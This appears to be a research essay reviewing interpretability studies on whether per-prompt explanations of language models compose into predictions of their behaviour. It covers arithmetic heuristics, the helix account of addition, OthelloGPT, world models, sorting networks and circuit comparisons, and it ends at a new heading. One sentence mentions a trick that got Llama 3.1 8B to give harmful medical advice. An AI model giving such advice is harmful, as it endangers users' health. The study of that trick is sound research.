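### From "226 − 68 =" to 158

Llama3-8B first processes each number on its own. Neurons in its first layer respond to simple numerical properties, such as being above 100 or ending in 8. A few attention heads then copy information to the position of the equals sign, where the model produces its answer. Three heads do this for all four basic operations. One copies the first number, one the operator and one the second number.

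From about the sixteenth layer, neurons at that position promote particular answers. The researchers confirmed this by training simple classifiers to read the correct answer from the model's activations. The classifiers worked well only at the equals sign and only from this layer on. Each of these neurons responds to a pattern in the problem, and the more active it is, the more it raises the logits of a fixed set of tokens. One is the neuron for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. Another is active when the result of a subtraction is divisible by 8, and raises the logits of numbers such as 192, 384 and 288. A third is active when the two numbers are equal, and raises the logit of 0.

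Weak preferences like these can together single out one answer. Suppose three heuristics each add 1 to the logits of the numbers they favour. The first favours numbers from 150 to 180, the second numbers ending in 8, and the third numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Of the 31 numbers the first favours, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and only 158 also has the right remainder, so it gets the highest total. The real model uses many more neurons of unequal strength. Some of them are *indirect*, which means they respond to just one of the two numbers in the problem and often pass information to later layers instead of promoting an answer.

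The circuit's faithfulness score compares the correct answer's logit with the highest logit of any token when every activation outside the circuit is replaced with an average over arithmetic prompts. The score averaged 0.96, ranging from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction. It isn't the share of answers that stay correct, because even a small fall in the correct answer's logit can make another number the model's top answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the 16 later layers were enough for high faithfulness, or about 3,200 neurons per operation.

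Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of these 3,200 neurons as heuristics of a few types, such as ranges, remainders and digit patterns. They compared the prompts that a proposed heuristic should cover with the same number of prompts on which the neuron was most active or contributed most to the answer. If at least 60% of the prompts matched, they labelled the neuron with that heuristic. A label can therefore be wrong about up to 40% of the prompts it covers, so it only roughly describes when the neuron activates.

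They also report that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it, but this figure seems too high. For each pair of operations, they divide the number of shared neurons by the number that are important for at least one of the two, and get 54% on average. With 3,200 important neurons for each operation, this means that two operations share about 70% of them on average, so at most about 30% can be unique to one operation. The 45% seems to be the fraction of the pair's combined neurons that isn't shared. With either figure, an explanation of a subtraction carries over only partly to a multiplication.

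### Removing heuristics

If a neuron implements a heuristic, removing it should mainly harm the prompts to which the heuristic applies. The researchers tested this one type of heuristic at a time. For the heuristic "the first number is even", for instance, they would take 100 correctly answered prompts with an even first number and 100 with an odd one, switch off every neuron with that label, and measure accuracy again. For most heuristics, accuracy fell more on the prompts to which the heuristic applied. Accuracy on those prompts fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%.

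Most answers therefore survived the loss of a heuristic that should have contributed to them. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. Some neurons don't respond to all the prompts their label covers, and each answer has support from several unrelated heuristics, so the others can often make up for the missing one.

In a second test, the researchers used a prompt's two numbers and correct answer to work out which heuristics should apply to it. Switching off neurons labelled with those heuristics reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons with other labels. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer chosen this way brought accuracy close to zero. This is a modest form of composition, because general descriptions of neurons correctly indicated which of them would matter for a particular prompt. The descriptions let us predict that the model will fail without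 those neurons, but not what number it will give instead.

The researchers also asked why the intact model gets some problems wrong. They compared 50 correct answers with 50 incorrect ones and found that, on average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong, but their total push towards the right answer was slightly lower. Counting the applicable heuristics would therefore have led to the wrong prediction. A forecast must account for their strengths and, since the difference in total push was slight, probably also for the strengths of the heuristics that favour other answers.

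### Do the heuristics predict the answers?

The rule for combining heuristics is unusually clear in this case. Within a layer, the model multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's fixed contribution and adds up the results. Neurons that promote answers directly therefore have nearly additive effects on the logits. Indirect heuristics combine less simply, because they change which later neurons become active.

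In principle, a researcher could use the labels to work out which neurons a new problem should activate, add up those neurons' contributions and predict the number with the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues instead calculated the total push towards the right answer from the model's actual activations on each problem, which requires running the model.

Such a forecast would also need to beat the simple baseline of always predicting that the model will answer correctly. For each model, this baseline is right as often as the model is, so its accuracy is the model's reported accuracy.

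| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions right, so knowing its heuristics could improve on the baseline only by predicting its wrong answers to the other 3%. Subtraction in GPT-J would be a much better test, because the model is wrong 91% of the time and a good account of its heuristics should predict which wrong number it gives.

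The range of problems is also small. There are 90,601 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 300, so anyone who wants to know the model's answers can run them all. Larger numbers would require new evidence. Llama3-8B splits numbers above 1,000 into several tokens, and a heuristic for results between 150 and 180 doesn't tell us how the model assembles an answer from several tokens.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave the account a harder test by posing the same arithmetic to three Llama-3 models as symbols, word problems and Python code. They identified the important neurons separately for each format, and the three sets overlapped most when limited to the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. The formats therefore share a small core of neurons and differ more in the less important ones. The shared neurons mostly belonged to the same families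 of heuristics in every format.

Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from wrong activations in a shared circuit, not from a separate circuit for each format. This is good evidence that the same heuristics recur across formats. But activations from a successful run on the same numbers already carry the right answer, so the repair doesn't show what went wrong earlier in the failed run. To predict which word problems a model will fail, one would need to know when the wording leads to the wrong activations.

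### A clock behind the rules

The same neurons might also be parts of a more orderly mechanism. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied Llama3.1-8B and two models from the heuristics study, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They argue that all three add numbers with versions of one algorithm, which they call the "Clock".

Imagine a dial with ten positions that shows the last digit of a number. To add 5 to 7, you start at 7 and turn the dial five places, which brings you to 2, the last digit of 12. A dial with a hundred positions does the same for the last two digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent numbers on dials with 2, 5, 10 and 100 positions, together with a straight line for overall size. (The combined shape is a kind of helix.) On their account, GPT-J adds in four steps:

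1. It represents each of the two numbers as a helix.
2. Attention heads move both to the end of the prompt.
3. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
4. Layers 19 to 27 read the sum from that helix and raise the logit of the answer.

The researchers tested the first step by activation patching. They ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first number, then replaced the representation of that number with a helix fitted to the original number. This raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21 in the best layer, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real activations. This is strong evidence that the helix captures most of the information the model uses about a number. But it doesn't distinguish between the two theories, because a bag of heuristics that uses the first number would also respond to the replacement.

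The evidence about neurons is more relevant to the dispute. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the input to each important neuron in GPT-J with a 27-parameter formula combining linear and periodic functions of the first number, the second number and their sum. Replacing the neurons' real inputs with the values from these formulas preserved roughly 75% of the performance across problems with 10,000 different pairs of numbers. A neuron that looks like a separate rule about last digits could therefore be using a periodic signal that many other neurons also use.

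This can matter for prediction. One addition neuron in Llama3-8B most favours the numbers 164, 163, 464, 363 and 63. A researcher who had examined only answers below 100 might have called it a heuristic for results in the low sixties and predicted that it would play no part when the answer is 163. A neuron reading a dial with a hundred positions should treat 63, 163 and 363 alike. Nikankin and colleagues label this neuron by its digit pattern, which leads to the same prediction, so their heuristics and the dials partly describe the same regularity. The two descriptions differ most for ranges of numbers. A rule for results from 150 to 180 makes no prediction about 250 to 280, where the dial would repeat unless the line for overall size prevents it.

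Each side has reasons to see the other's account as incomplete. Nikankin and colleagues knew of earlier evidence for wave-like number features, but regard these as only part of a mechanism that includes many other kinds of heuristic. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how GPT-J combines two helices into one, which is the central step of the algorithm. Many small heuristics could conceivably perform that step. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one method among several, particularly in Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum has less influence. In further tests, the helix captured less than a general-purpose summary of the activations for integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation.

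### A thousand rules for one board game

A similar dispute concerns OthelloGPT, a network that reads the moves of an Othello game and predicts which moves are legal next. In Othello, a player places a piece to trap a straight line of the opponent's pieces between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped pieces then change colour. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), by jylin, JackS, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, argues that the network computes the state of the board and the legal moves through many independent rules, each about a small part of the board.

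They counted 1,036 patterns of pieces that make some move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. They looked for neurons that are active when one of a few such patterns is present and inactive otherwise. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons did this almost perfectly. Near-perfect neurons in three of the network's eight layers covered 75.2% of the patterns, or 90.6% with a looser threshold.

Switching off one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its own move by 1.5% on average and changed the probabilities of other squares by only 0.03%. This supports the claim that the rules are separate, because damaging a shared procedure for checking lines would probably affect the whole board. In the last layer, switching off a pattern neuron instead raised the probability of its move by 15% on average, so these neurons suppress moves that earlier ones promote. The researchers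 suggest that this helps the network spread its predictions evenly over all legal moves, which its training on random games rewarded.

Rules also correct one another. One early rule treats three neighbouring squares as the opponent's whenever a player moves to A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied. This is often right, but the rule also applies when the player already owns B4 or C4, and the network then represents those squares correctly only in later layers. An accurate explanation of the early rule would give the wrong forecast if it left out this correction.

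The post leaves open the possibility of a single succinct algorithm alongside the rules. One commenter questioned whether the two are alternatives. An ordinary program for finding legal moves checks the squares one after another. If a machine ran all the checks at once, an observer would see many small, local computations and no obvious algorithm. The commenter suggests asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules. A short description can generate OthelloGPT's 1,036 board patterns, since they all follow from the rule for legal moves.

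For most purposes, that short description also predicts the model's behaviour better than the list of heuristics does. OthelloGPT's top prediction is an illegal move in about 0.01% of cases, so anyone who knows the rules of Othello can predict that its first choice will be legal and almost always be right. The list of heuristics would be useful if it predicted the rare errors, perhaps in positions whose patterns have no reliable neuron. The OthelloGPT post proposes something close to the right test: rebuilding the network by hand from the discovered rules. If the rebuilt network made the same mistakes in new games, that would be strong evidence that the explanations compose.

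Chess gives a reason not to generalise from Othello to other games. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela internally represents future optimal moves and that these representations are crucial to its output in some positions. A list of rules about the current board would leave out this look-ahead.

### The taxi model with a good map

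*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) points out that a program could predict the next board in noughts and crosses perfectly from a lookup table, without anything we would want to call a model of the game. Researchers can also overlook a model that a network does have, as they seem to have done with a network that gives directions.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan to predict the next turn from the starting point, the destination and the turns so far. The best network, trained on random walks, chose legal turns 99% of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from its routes, the map was a tangle, and the network performed badly when they forced it to take detours. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the real map.

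In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the same network and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could tell from the network's activations at least 90% of the time that the taxi was there. In one test of whether the network uses this information, they subtracted the representation of the taxi's current intersection and added that of another, one move from the destination. The network then chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position in 93% of 200 cases. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it in 8% of cases when the edit used random intersections. A separate "compass" represents the direction of the destination and favours turns towards it.

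A researcher who explained this network's turns one at a time could easily have ended up with a bag of heuristics. Each intersection's representation raises the logits of the turns that are legal there, so "it turned north-east because it was at this corner" would often be true. The researcher could collect a true rule for each of the 4,516 intersections. But these rules leave out how the network updates its position after every turn, so they wouldn't predict what happens when someone changes the taxi's position on the network's internal map.

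The two views also lead to different predictions about mistakes. If the network had learned a false map, we would expect it to keep going wrong at the same false streets. Beckmann and colleagues trace its mistakes mainly to the network losing track of its position. Its representations of different intersections overlap, and when the signal for the true position is weak, the network can act as if it were somewhere else. This happens mostly on long rides that are still far from their destination. Such situations make up 0.1% of those in training but 5.4% of those in a test with distant destinations. In that test, the network made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides. Artificially strengthening the signal for the true position reduced this to 2.7%.

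A researcher who checked only whether each turn was legal would miss many of these slips. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar representations, so the network usually confuses an intersection with another that allows the same turns. The researcher would also have no warning of when a worse slip is likely.

Some networks of this kind may not have a map. In a network trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections with the same reliability, even though it too had a working compass. It never reached its destination in the detour test, whereas the network trained on random walks did so in 63.1% of rides. A patchwork of partial devices may well be the right description of the network trained on shortest routes.

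### Two ways to sort a list

Different mechanisms can also produce the same answers throughout training. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained many small networks to sort lists of 16 different numbers. The networks had the same design and saw the same data in the same order, and differed only in their random starting weights. All of them learned the task with essentially perfect accuracy.

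Each network had two attention layers. When the researchers removed the second, some networks still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of the others fell to around zero. The networks that still sorted had learned a *single-stage* solution, in which the first attention layer picks out several candidates for the next number and later parts of the network choose among them. The others had learned a *two-stage* solution, in which the first layer deals mainly with numbers that are close together. The second layer contributes more when the next number is further away, apparently helped by a rough upper limit from the first. Only the two-stage networks kept sorting almost perfectly on lists longer than 16.

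Longer lists are harder for the single-stage networks because the numbers in them are more tightly packed. In a random list of 16 numbers between 1 and 128, about one in eight of the gaps between neighbouring values is exactly 1, compared with half in a list of 64 and all of them in a list of all 128. Single-stage networks can't sort a run of consecutive numbers even when the list is short. Random lists of 16 almost never consist of such a run, so these networks get a perfect score in ordinary tests at that length.

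This gives some support to the view that explanations can help predict behaviour. A researcher who had found why a single-stage network fails on 16 consecutive numbers could have predicted its failure on long lists before trying any. But the researcher would have had to look for that weakness deliberately, because explaining correct answers to random lists would hardly ever have revealed it. An explanation of one network could also mislead about similar networks. In one set of 100 networks, 26 learned the two-stage solution, but all 100 did when the second layer's starting weights were slightly larger.

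A forecaster can't simply learn which kind of solution to trust, either. Gatmiry and colleagues also trained networks to find the smallest number in a list, and again only some relied on the second attention layer. This time the single-stage networks did better on longer lists. The two-stage ones did poorly when many numbers were close to the minimum, which is common in long lists but rare in short ones.

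## Do explanations of different prompts share the same parts?

The arithmetic heuristics recur across problems, but researchers found them by pooling many prompts of a single kind. Someone who explains prompts one at a time might find different parts each time. Explanations of old prompts can help predict the model's behaviour on a new one only if some parts recur and do roughly the same thing each time.

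### From one prompt to a graph

Researchers often explain a single output with an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how parts of the model influenced one another to produce it. Neurons are hard to interpret in such a graph because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a *replacement model* that uses components called transcoders in place of the neurons. A transcoder is trained to imitate what the neurons compute using *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and they are usually easier to interpret than neurons.

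According to *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026), the nodes of such a graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate outputs, and *error nodes* for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Each connection has a number for how much one node directly contributes to another.

These numbers hold only for the prompt in question. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the method freezes the model's nonlinear steps, including how strongly each token attends to the others, at their values on that prompt. Suppose a feature for "Dallas" has an activation of 2, an attention head passes 90% of it to the end of the prompt, and each unit that arrives raises the logit of "Austin" by 0.5. The graph then shows a contribution of 0.9. If the head passed on only 10% in another prompt, the contribution would be 0.1. The graph doesn't explain why the head attended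 so strongly to "Dallas", so readers can't tell from it whether the head would do the same in another prompt.

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* says the graphs describe the computation on chosen prompts, and the company's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says they partially reveal the steps behind a particular output. Neither description implies that a graph applies to other prompts, so researchers have to test that separately.

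The graphs are also large. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (2026), Birardi and Paulo note that a short factual prompt routinely produces 600 to 5,000 features in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. An experienced researcher reportedly needs about two hours to read one graph by hand.

### Who gets the snack?

Franco, Rohr and colleagues compared explanations of single prompts in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026). They used *indirect object identification*, a much-studied task in which the model has to name the person who receives something. For example, the right continuation of "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" is "Justin".

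Their method addresses what the attribution graph above leaves out, namely why an attention head attends where it does. In outline, the researchers:

1. start from the components that directly raise the logit of the right name;
2. split what each attention head reads into *signals*, each of which comes from one earlier component and lies along one direction to which the head is sensitive;
3. remove the most important signals one by one until the head's attention to a given token falls below a threshold, and record the removed signals as the cause of that attention;
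4. repeat this for the heads that sent those signals, and so on back through the network.

This requires only one run of the model and no second prompt for comparison. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, the average circuit for this task has 85 components and 154 connections.

The researchers traced prompts for which the model chose the right name. The recipient's name came first in half of them, as in the sentence about Justin, and second in the rest, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". The prompts used 15 wordings. The researchers measured how much each pair of circuits had in common and grouped similar circuits.

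GPT-2 Small's circuits split cleanly into two groups, one for each order of the names, and the wording made no clear difference within either group. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed more groups, which were small and followed the wording. Predictions about Pythia based on which prompt changes matter in GPT-2 would therefore have been wrong.

The two groups in GPT-2 share many signals, but they differ in an important way in what reaches one attention head, which moves the chosen name to the output. When the recipient comes second, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair", which leads the later head to her name. Justin comes first in his sentence, so that signal can't identify him, and the head relies on more general signals about repeated or parallel structure.

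A researcher who had explained only sentences like the one about Kelly might conclude that GPT-2 names the second person, and so predict "Daniel" for the sentence about Justin. The explanations could all be correct, but the prediction would be wrong because the researcher hasn't identified when they apply. But that condition seems to be simple. If two explanations cover most prompts of this kind, the researcher doesn't need a new one for every sentence.

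The labels are less certain than the groups. A language model wrote each label after seeing texts in which the signal was strong, and the researchers then used a language model to judge whether the label fitted. The label fitted those texts reliably better than random ones for 63% of signals in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive but not conclusive.

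They also gave the task to mGPT, a multilingual model, in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names, then by language within each order. The model reused the same components across languages, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language. Closely related languages had more similar circuits. The distance between two languages' circuits had a correlation of 0.88 with how distantly the languages are related, though this is based on only six pairs of languages.

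A forecaster who knows that an attention head matters in English can expect it to matter in Spanish too, but can't assume that it will respond to the same thing in both languages.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied their prompts much less. The model should continue a repeated sequence, for example by answering "D" after "A B C D … A B C". Each prompt contains five unrelated words, then the target word, ten more unrelated words, and the first five again.

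Only the frequency of the words in the model's training text varied. The researchers used four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and a mixed condition that sampled words from all four according to their frequency. They studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

They found the circuits by pruning. The procedure replaces the value of one connection between two components with its value from a corrupted prompt, in which the repeated words are swapped for random ones. If the output hardly changes, the procedure permanently deletes the connection and moves on to the next. Three runs for each model and condition, each with fresh prompts, produced 75 circuits in total. Each circuit summarises many prompts, so the study compares kinds of prompt, not individual prompts.

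In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average only 37% of their combined connections. In every model except the smallest, the circuits for rare words were also larger. These differences alone do not show that the models copy rare and common words in different ways.

But two circuits from the same band in the largest model shared only 39% of their connections. Each circuit also did nearly as well on prompts from the other conditions as on its own prompts.

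| Model | Accuracy on the circuit's own condition | Accuracy on the other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 88% | 86% |

The circuits also have a common core, though its extent depends on how strictly one defines "common". The connections found in all five conditions recover between 14% (in the largest model) and 71% (in the smallest) of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the connections found in three or four conditions closes at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model with more than 70 million parameters. Connections found in only one condition add almost nothing.

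Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that "band-specific" connections, which they define as connections found in only one condition, help other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that such connections add almost nothing. The reported gains equal the whole gap between the strictest core and the full circuit, so the test seems to have added back every connection outside that core, not just those found in one condition. If so, it measures the transfer of whole circuits, which the table already shows.

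In another experiment, which didn't depend on the circuits, the researchers patched the model's internal state at the end of one prompt into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output then followed the patched state at least 94% of the time. Whether the two prompts came from the same band made practically no difference.

The largest model is a substantial exception to the averages in the table. Its circuits found on the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, but those found on common words scored only 71.7% on rare ones. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the connections in the others. This is plausible, but a forecaster would still have a problem, because an explanation built from easy prompts can leave out parts that harder prompts need, even if the underlying mechanism is the same.

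The researchers repeated the main analyses on a grammar task, in which the model must choose "is" or "are" to match a subject despite a misleading noun in between. Circuits again transferred broadly between frequency bands, and the connections found in most conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. The difference in size between rare-word and common-word circuits did not recur, and the advantage in transfer was reversed in four of the five models.

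### Checking that the test can find a difference

Finding no difference is weak evidence unless the test could have detected one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten very small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicates whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can have different right answers.

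Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised table, and disabling the other main components of those layers did the opposite. So the researchers knew before looking for circuits that the two rules relied on different mechanisms in these six models.

In these models, circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections, while circuits for different rules shared 21%. Circuits for one rule gave the right answer on 99.9% of that rule's prompts and 57.7% of the other rule's prompts. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, because the researchers scored each rule's answer against the other rule's answer. The procedure that found broad transfer between rare and common words can therefore also detect a failure to transfer.

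However, the two rules differ very cleanly. In a large pretrained model, two mechanisms might overlap for most of their length or compete on the same prompt, and Bayat Makou and colleagues don't claim that their procedure would detect this. They estimate that their main test could miss a circuit's advantage on its own condition if that advantage were smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Their circuits record which components are connected, but not which features pass along a connection or at which word, so differences at that level would not show up. They tested only one family of models, two simple tasks and one kind of variation.

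### When a difference between circuits matters

Redundancy can explain why two circuits look different but do the same job. Suppose a model can carry some information by a left route or a right route, and either is enough. If the pruning procedure tests the left route first, it deletes that route, because the output doesn't change while the right one is still there. The right route is now essential, so the procedure keeps it. If it had tested the right route first, it would have kept the left one. The two possible circuits share no connections, even though they describe the same behaviour in the same model.

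A slight change in the prompts can change the choice between the routes. This would explain why word frequency had a small but reliable effect on which connections survived, with no corresponding difference in what the circuits could do.

Shared parts don't establish a shared function either. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-2 Medium's circuits for naming the recipient and for a task about coloured objects shared about 78% of their attention heads. But Franco and colleagues found one head that did the same job in both orders of the names while receiving quite different signals, a difference that comparing only the lists of heads would have missed.

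The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Franco and colleagues changed the structure of the sentence, which also changed the information that identifies the right name. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the sentence pattern fixed and changed only the words in it. The studies also recorded different things, and a method that records only the connections between components could find the same circuit for two prompts whose signals differ.

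Bayat Makou and colleagues also point out that Franco and colleagues ran no transfer tests. The clean split by name order shows that GPT-2's circuits vary systematically, but it is weaker evidence that they work differently. One such test would keep only the signals in the circuit for sentences like Kelly's, block the rest, and run the model on sentences like Justin's. If the model still named Justin, the visible difference between the circuits would matter much less.

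Comparing whole attribution graphs needs similar care. Friedman and Song edited single facts in Gemma-2-2B, for example moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and compared the graphs for the same prompt before and after. Across 500 edits, 94.4% of the features in the new graph counted as newly appeared. The researchers then set a threshold for a notable change, based on how much features changed on prompts about facts they hadn't edited. Only 14.0% of the features rose by more than this threshold, so treating every difference between the two graphs as part of the new fact would have been badly misleading.

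### Circuits that fail on their own task

Even a circuit that seems to explain a task can fail on ordinary examples of it. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found in 2024 that the well-known circuit for naming the recipient fails systematically on some types of harmless input.

Average scores can hide such failures. Suppose a circuit reproduces the model's answers on 96 of 100 prompts, and the other four are the only ones that mention three people. The circuit's average score would be high, but it would be wrong on every prompt with three people. A forecaster needs to know what the failed prompts have in common as well as how many there are.

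The way researchers score a circuit matters at least as much. They can keep only the connections listed in the circuit, or they can keep every outgoing connection of any component in it, which is more lenient and which Bayat Makou and colleagues say most studies do. In Pythia-1.4B, the strictest shared core gets about 12% of the prompts right under the first method and about 97% under the second, so most of the accuracy under the second method depends on connections that aren't listed in the circuit. A high faithfulness score from the lenient method is therefore poor evidence that the listed connections are enough to predict the model's behaviour.

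### Features that keep coming back

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) looked for features that recur across explanations of different prompts. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a concept from a model's internal activations, for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. They then built attribution graphs that explain a probe's score on a prompt instead of the model's next word.

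The graphs varied from prompt to prompt, but some features recurred. Across 100 prompts per concept in Gemma-2-2B, the features that best predicted a probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times more often than a random feature. One feature that responds to insults about people's mental capacity appeared in roughly half of the toxicity graphs.

This comparison is biased towards finding recurrence. A feature that appears in only one of a hundred prompts can't do much to predict scores across all of them, so the best predictors tend to be features that recur. Random features are also a weak baseline, because most features are inactive on most prompts. A more informative test would choose the features on one set of prompts, then measure how often they appear and what they do on another.

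A feature can also recur often without making a difference. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but it was almost equally active for positive and negative texts. Palit and colleagues think it detects the kind of text rather than whether the text is favourable. Another feature appeared in the graphs of 71 prompts that required reasoning and none that required only recall. It responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", so it may detect a style of question that happened to be common in the reasoning prompts. More generally, the reasoning markers remained specific to particular prompts.

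The graphs also explain the probes' scores rather than the model's choices. When the researchers removed the features found only in the toxicity probe's graphs, the probe's score fell sharply but the model's next word never changed. For truthfulness, the same kind of removal changed the next word a quarter of the time. Removing the features found only in graphs for the next word changed that word in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the concept, and hardly affected the probes. The recurring features are therefore good evidence that Gemma-2-2B represents some concepts similarly across prompts, but only indirect evidence that its choices have recurring causes.

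### Pooling explanations over prompts

One prompt is often not enough to show what a feature does. Birardi and Paulo describe a feature that was active on the final word of the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", so it looked like a detector for "is". When they ran the model on five related prompts, the feature was active on "is", "the" and "as", all of which came shortly before "capital". Its activation reached about 63 just before "capital" in one of the new prompts, compared with 3.6 in the original. The feature seems to make the model more likely to output "capital".

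Birardi and Paulo use this kind of evidence to sort a graph's features into named groups, such as one for Texas or one for saying "Austin". To test the groups, they take a prompt about a city in one state and suppress the groups for the city, the state and the state's capital. They also amplify the corresponding groups from another state's graph, and check whether the model gives the other state's capital.

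With Dallas as the target, this worked for 40 of the 49 other states. Hand-labelled groups worked for 38, sets chosen only for their influence in the graph worked for 6, and random sets of the same number of features worked for none. This is better evidence for composition than counting how often features appear, because features found in one prompt's explanation had the expected effect in a different prompt.

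The swap's success rate varied by subject. It was 72.8% across all pairs of states, 77.8% for book characters and their authors, 41.7% for products and their companies' founders, and 18.9% for paintings and their painters. The researchers had developed the method on the state capitals. For each pair, they also tried up to seven combinations of groups, searched for an effective strength where the default failed, and counted the best result. A forecaster who had to choose the combination and strength in advance would presumably succeed less often.

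In *ADAG* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues pool over prompts differently. For every feature in every prompt, they calculate how much each input word contributed to it and how much it contributed to each candidate output. They then group features whose contribution profiles are similar on average across the prompts in which both appear. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method recovered the known steps for finding a state capital. It also found groups of neurons behind a trick that got the model to give harmful medical advice.

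The averaging rule sets the similarity of two features to zero if they never appear in the same prompt, however alike they are. This is a weakness for studying composition, because the method can't directly detect when the model uses different features for the same job in different prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues' results raise that possibility.

Pooling explanations can help or hurt, depending on what the prompts have in common. In the copying task, keeping only the connections found in most runs raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, because the disagreements between runs were mostly noise. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs for this reason. But pooling GPT-2's circuits over both orders of the names would mix two sets of signals, and the average might describe neither. A researcher should probably group the explanations first, as Franco and colleagues did,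 and pool only within a group. They would then need a rule for assigning a new prompt to a group before running the model.

### How small the models are

Most of this evidence comes from small models. GPT-2 Small has about 124 million parameters, the Pythia models have at most 1.4 billion, and Gemma-2-2B has fewer than 3 billion. The models in the two-rule control have only four layers. Llama 3.1 8B is the largest model whose results appear above, while the largest openly published models have hundreds of billions of parameters. One reason is the computing time required. Finding the 75 circuits for the copying task alone took about 736 hours on graphics processors.

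Some older and less detailed evidence comes from commercial models. Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, reports Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. Arora and colleagues note that earlier studies found very similar steps in a Claude Haiku model and in Llama 3.1 8B for the question about Dallas, where each model first recalled the state and then its capital. These results suggest that recurrence isn't limited to very small models. But they cover only translations of one prompt and one well-studied question, so they are much weaker evidence than the transfer tests on Pythia.

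In the Pythia family, the share of a circuit's connections found in all five conditions fell from 74% in the smallest model to 27% in the largest. Over the same range, a circuit's performance on other conditions came closer to its performance on its own condition. If both trends continued, explanations of different prompts in a much larger model would overlap even less but be more interchangeable. However, five models are too few to establish these trends, and part of the pattern may reflect how badly the smallest model does the task.

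## Do people shown explanations of some choices predict others better?

Explanations can share many parts without helping anyone predict what a model will do. A more direct test is to show an observer some of the model's decisions with explanations, then ask what it will do on new inputs. A model is *simulatable* to the extent that an observer (a person or another model) can predict its outputs.

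Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, use two tests of this kind. In *forward simulation*, observers study a set of explained decisions and then predict the model's output on unrelated inputs. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see one input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output when that input is altered. Forward simulation is closer to testing whether explanations of single decisions add up to broader predictions, since counterfactual simulation tests only whether one explanation helps observers predict the effects of changing its own input.

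### Rules with a stated scope

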